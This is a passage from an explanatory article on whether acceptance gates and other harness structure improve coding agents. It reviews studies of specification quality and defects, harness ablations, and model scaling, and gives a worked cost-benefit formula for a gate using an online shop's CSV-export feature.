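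A separate reviewer does not guarantee better results either. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with planted errors in which a reviewer in a fresh session found more errors than a second review in the original session. But the fresh reviewer did not do significantly better than a single review in the original session or a separate reviewer that knew the context.

### What project histories can show

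Researchers have also looked for a connection between specifications and defects in existing projects. These studies cover far more work than an experiment can, but the teams in them chose their own methods.

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, including whether someone could verify the requirements. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. Code in the top third was also less complex.

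Better specifications may have prevented bugs, but there are other explanations. The best-documented third of projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so they may simply have had more people to review code. A project that adds many features also has a lower share of bug fixes, even if it has as many bugs. When Claudino and colleagues counted bugs and security flaws relative to code size, the results were mixed. They treat the associations as ideas for further research.

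Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) covers much more material, with 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source projects. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a link to an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests), a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description of the change.

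These indicators show that someone wrote down a purpose for the change, but not whether the text contained acceptance criteria or whether anyone checked the code against it. A pull request for the CSV download could qualify by linking to an issue that reads "customers want exports". A difference in defects, in either direction, would therefore be weak evidence about gates. Agarwal and colleagues add that Hill's results are not directly comparable with studies of the specification files that tools like Spec Kit create.

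Much of the other evidence comes from demonstrations, and not all are favourable. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) reports long run times and "a sea of markdown documents" when rebuilding one feature of a hobby app. This was a single trial, so its disappointing result is no more conclusive than Anthropic's successful one.

### Added structure and stronger models

The most thorough null result concerns other parts of a harness. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on past data-science competitions, where an agent must build an accurate predictive model. Unlike Anthropic's comparison, it kept the language model, hardware and time the same.

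Letting the language model run code and edit files made by far the largest difference. Beyond that, no added structure brought a statistically significant gain. The simplest version was a single agent that worked for 24 hours with a few tools, and the harness prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. This setup matched or beat four elaborate open-source harnesses with every frontier model tested. One of those harnesses had a higher average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the difference could have been chance.

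The added structures included rules for choosing which solution to improve, helper agents, and teams working in parallel, but none was an acceptance gate. An agent in the competitions can also measure its progress by testing its predictions on data it has set aside. The shop's agent has no such score for the requirement "never show another customer's orders".

One result suggests a need for better checking. On a subset of 14 competitions, three agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages won medals in 33% of cases, compared with 56% for a single agent. The three would have won medals in 53% if they had always submitted their best attempt, but they often produced a good solution and then chose a worse one. Brilliantov and colleagues recommend that harness designers prioritize reducing this kind of loss.

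Other results also show stronger models gaining less from a harness. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that improves itself. On 500 software tasks, the final version raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 51.8% to 61.0%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 70.0% to 73.8%. This comparison favours GPT-5.4 because the harness had developed around that model. Sonnet also had fewer failures left to fix. The harness eliminated 19% of GPT-5.4's failures and 13% of Sonnet's, so the ratio between the two gains is smaller by this measure than in percentage points (9.2 and 3.8).

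If gates help weaker models more, a team could use them to save money. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) examines this possibility with 30 pull requests, 25 of which contain planted defects, such as code that breaks a project's own rules. Its main conclusion is that external feedback lets cheaper coding agents repair such violations. The shop might therefore be able to use a cheap model with a script at each gate instead of an expensive model without scripts.

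### Whether gates outlive model improvements

This evidence may mean that gates compensate for weaknesses that better models no longer have. Anthropic had already removed another part of its harness for this reason. It had been restarting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an empty context window to stop the model from finishing early, but Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so the restarts became "dead weight". Anthropic then removed the sprints with the next model.

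Developers can also train a model to do what a harness used to do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) cites earlier work that trained models to search for solutions and backtrack after a mistake without outside help. A model trained to test its own work thoroughly might need fewer checks from the harness.

The other reading is that gates stay useful for tasks at the limit of what the model can do. That limit rises as models improve, but people also give them larger tasks. Rajasekaran, who takes this view, found that with Opus 4.6 the evaluator became unnecessary for some tasks but still helped with the most difficult parts of a build. Anthropic's figures for its Outcomes feature also fit this reading, since the gains were largest on the hardest problems.

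Some tasks are certainly beyond what agents can do reliably. *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026) tested agents on 20 software tasks that each take hours, and no agent completed more than 30% of its attempts. They failed partly because they checked their own work poorly and stopped too early. Newer models may do better, but people can then write harder tasks.

The two readings agree about much of what should happen. They differ when the tasks become harder along with the models:

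| Test | If gates compensate for passing weaknesses | If gates help at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Give a newer model the same tasks | The benefit shrinks | The benefit shrinks |
| Give a weaker model the same tasks | The benefit is larger, unless the tasks are far too hard | The benefit is larger, unless the tasks are far too hard |
| Give a newer model harder tasks, so that it fails as often as the old one did | The benefit still shrinks | The benefit stays about the same |

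Most existing comparisons correspond to the first two rows, so they can't show which reading is correct. For the third row, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, with and without gates, at equal cost. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found in its earlier experiments that a better model often helped more than a better harness, but it notes that this doesn't establish that harnesses will become irrelevant.

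#### Separating hard stages from long runs

Such an experiment should also distinguish two sources of failure. A milestone may be too difficult for the agent, or the agent may fail because earlier work has filled its context or left bugs behind. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a method for telling them apart. Researchers divide the task into stages, each with an acceptance condition, and start the agent at each stage with all earlier stages correctly completed. Let qᵢ be its chance of passing stage i from that starting point. If every stage is required and the length of the run does no harm, the chance of completing the whole task should be:

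q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

Suppose the shop's agent has a 90% chance of passing each of the four CSV milestones from a correct starting point. It should complete about 66% of full runs (0.9⁴). If it completes only 40%, the missing 26 percentage points come from the length of the run. A gate can reduce this gap by catching bugs before later work depends on them. It can also raise the chance of passing each milestone by sending failed work back for repair.

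In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, models from early 2026 could handle the milestones one at a time, so most of the difficulty came from accumulated errors. Newer models might accumulate fewer errors, which would shrink the gap and make gates useful mainly for the hardest stages.

Some gates also supply information that a better model cannot work out by itself, such as whether the shop wants cancelled orders in the file. Neither reading predicts that this benefit will disappear, and the results with supplied specifications in *SWE-Proof* suggest that it can be large.

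#### When a gate pays for itself

A team can estimate whether a particular gate is worthwhile without settling the dispute. Let p be the chance that the work is correct before the check, a the rate of false fails and b the rate of false passes, as before. Let L be the amount saved by catching a fault at the gate instead of later, r the cost of an unnecessary repair, and g the cost of running the gate. The expected saving is:

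(1 − p)(1 − b)L − p × a × r − g

Suppose a gate rejects 10% of correct work and misses 20% of faults. It costs $10 to run, and an unnecessary repair costs $20. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the gate pays for itself when catching a fault saves more than $35. If a better model is right 95% of the time, catching a fault has to save more than about $300. This calculation assumes that the agent repairs every fault the gate finds and that unnecessary repairs do no damage. The second assumption may be optimistic. Abdo and Brom cite a study in which agents that were repeatedly asked to improve code kept editing it even when it was already clean.

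With a better model, the shop might therefore reasonably drop a gate that checks the wording of an error message. The access control gate would still be worth running, because showing one customer's orders to another could easily cost the shop more than $300.
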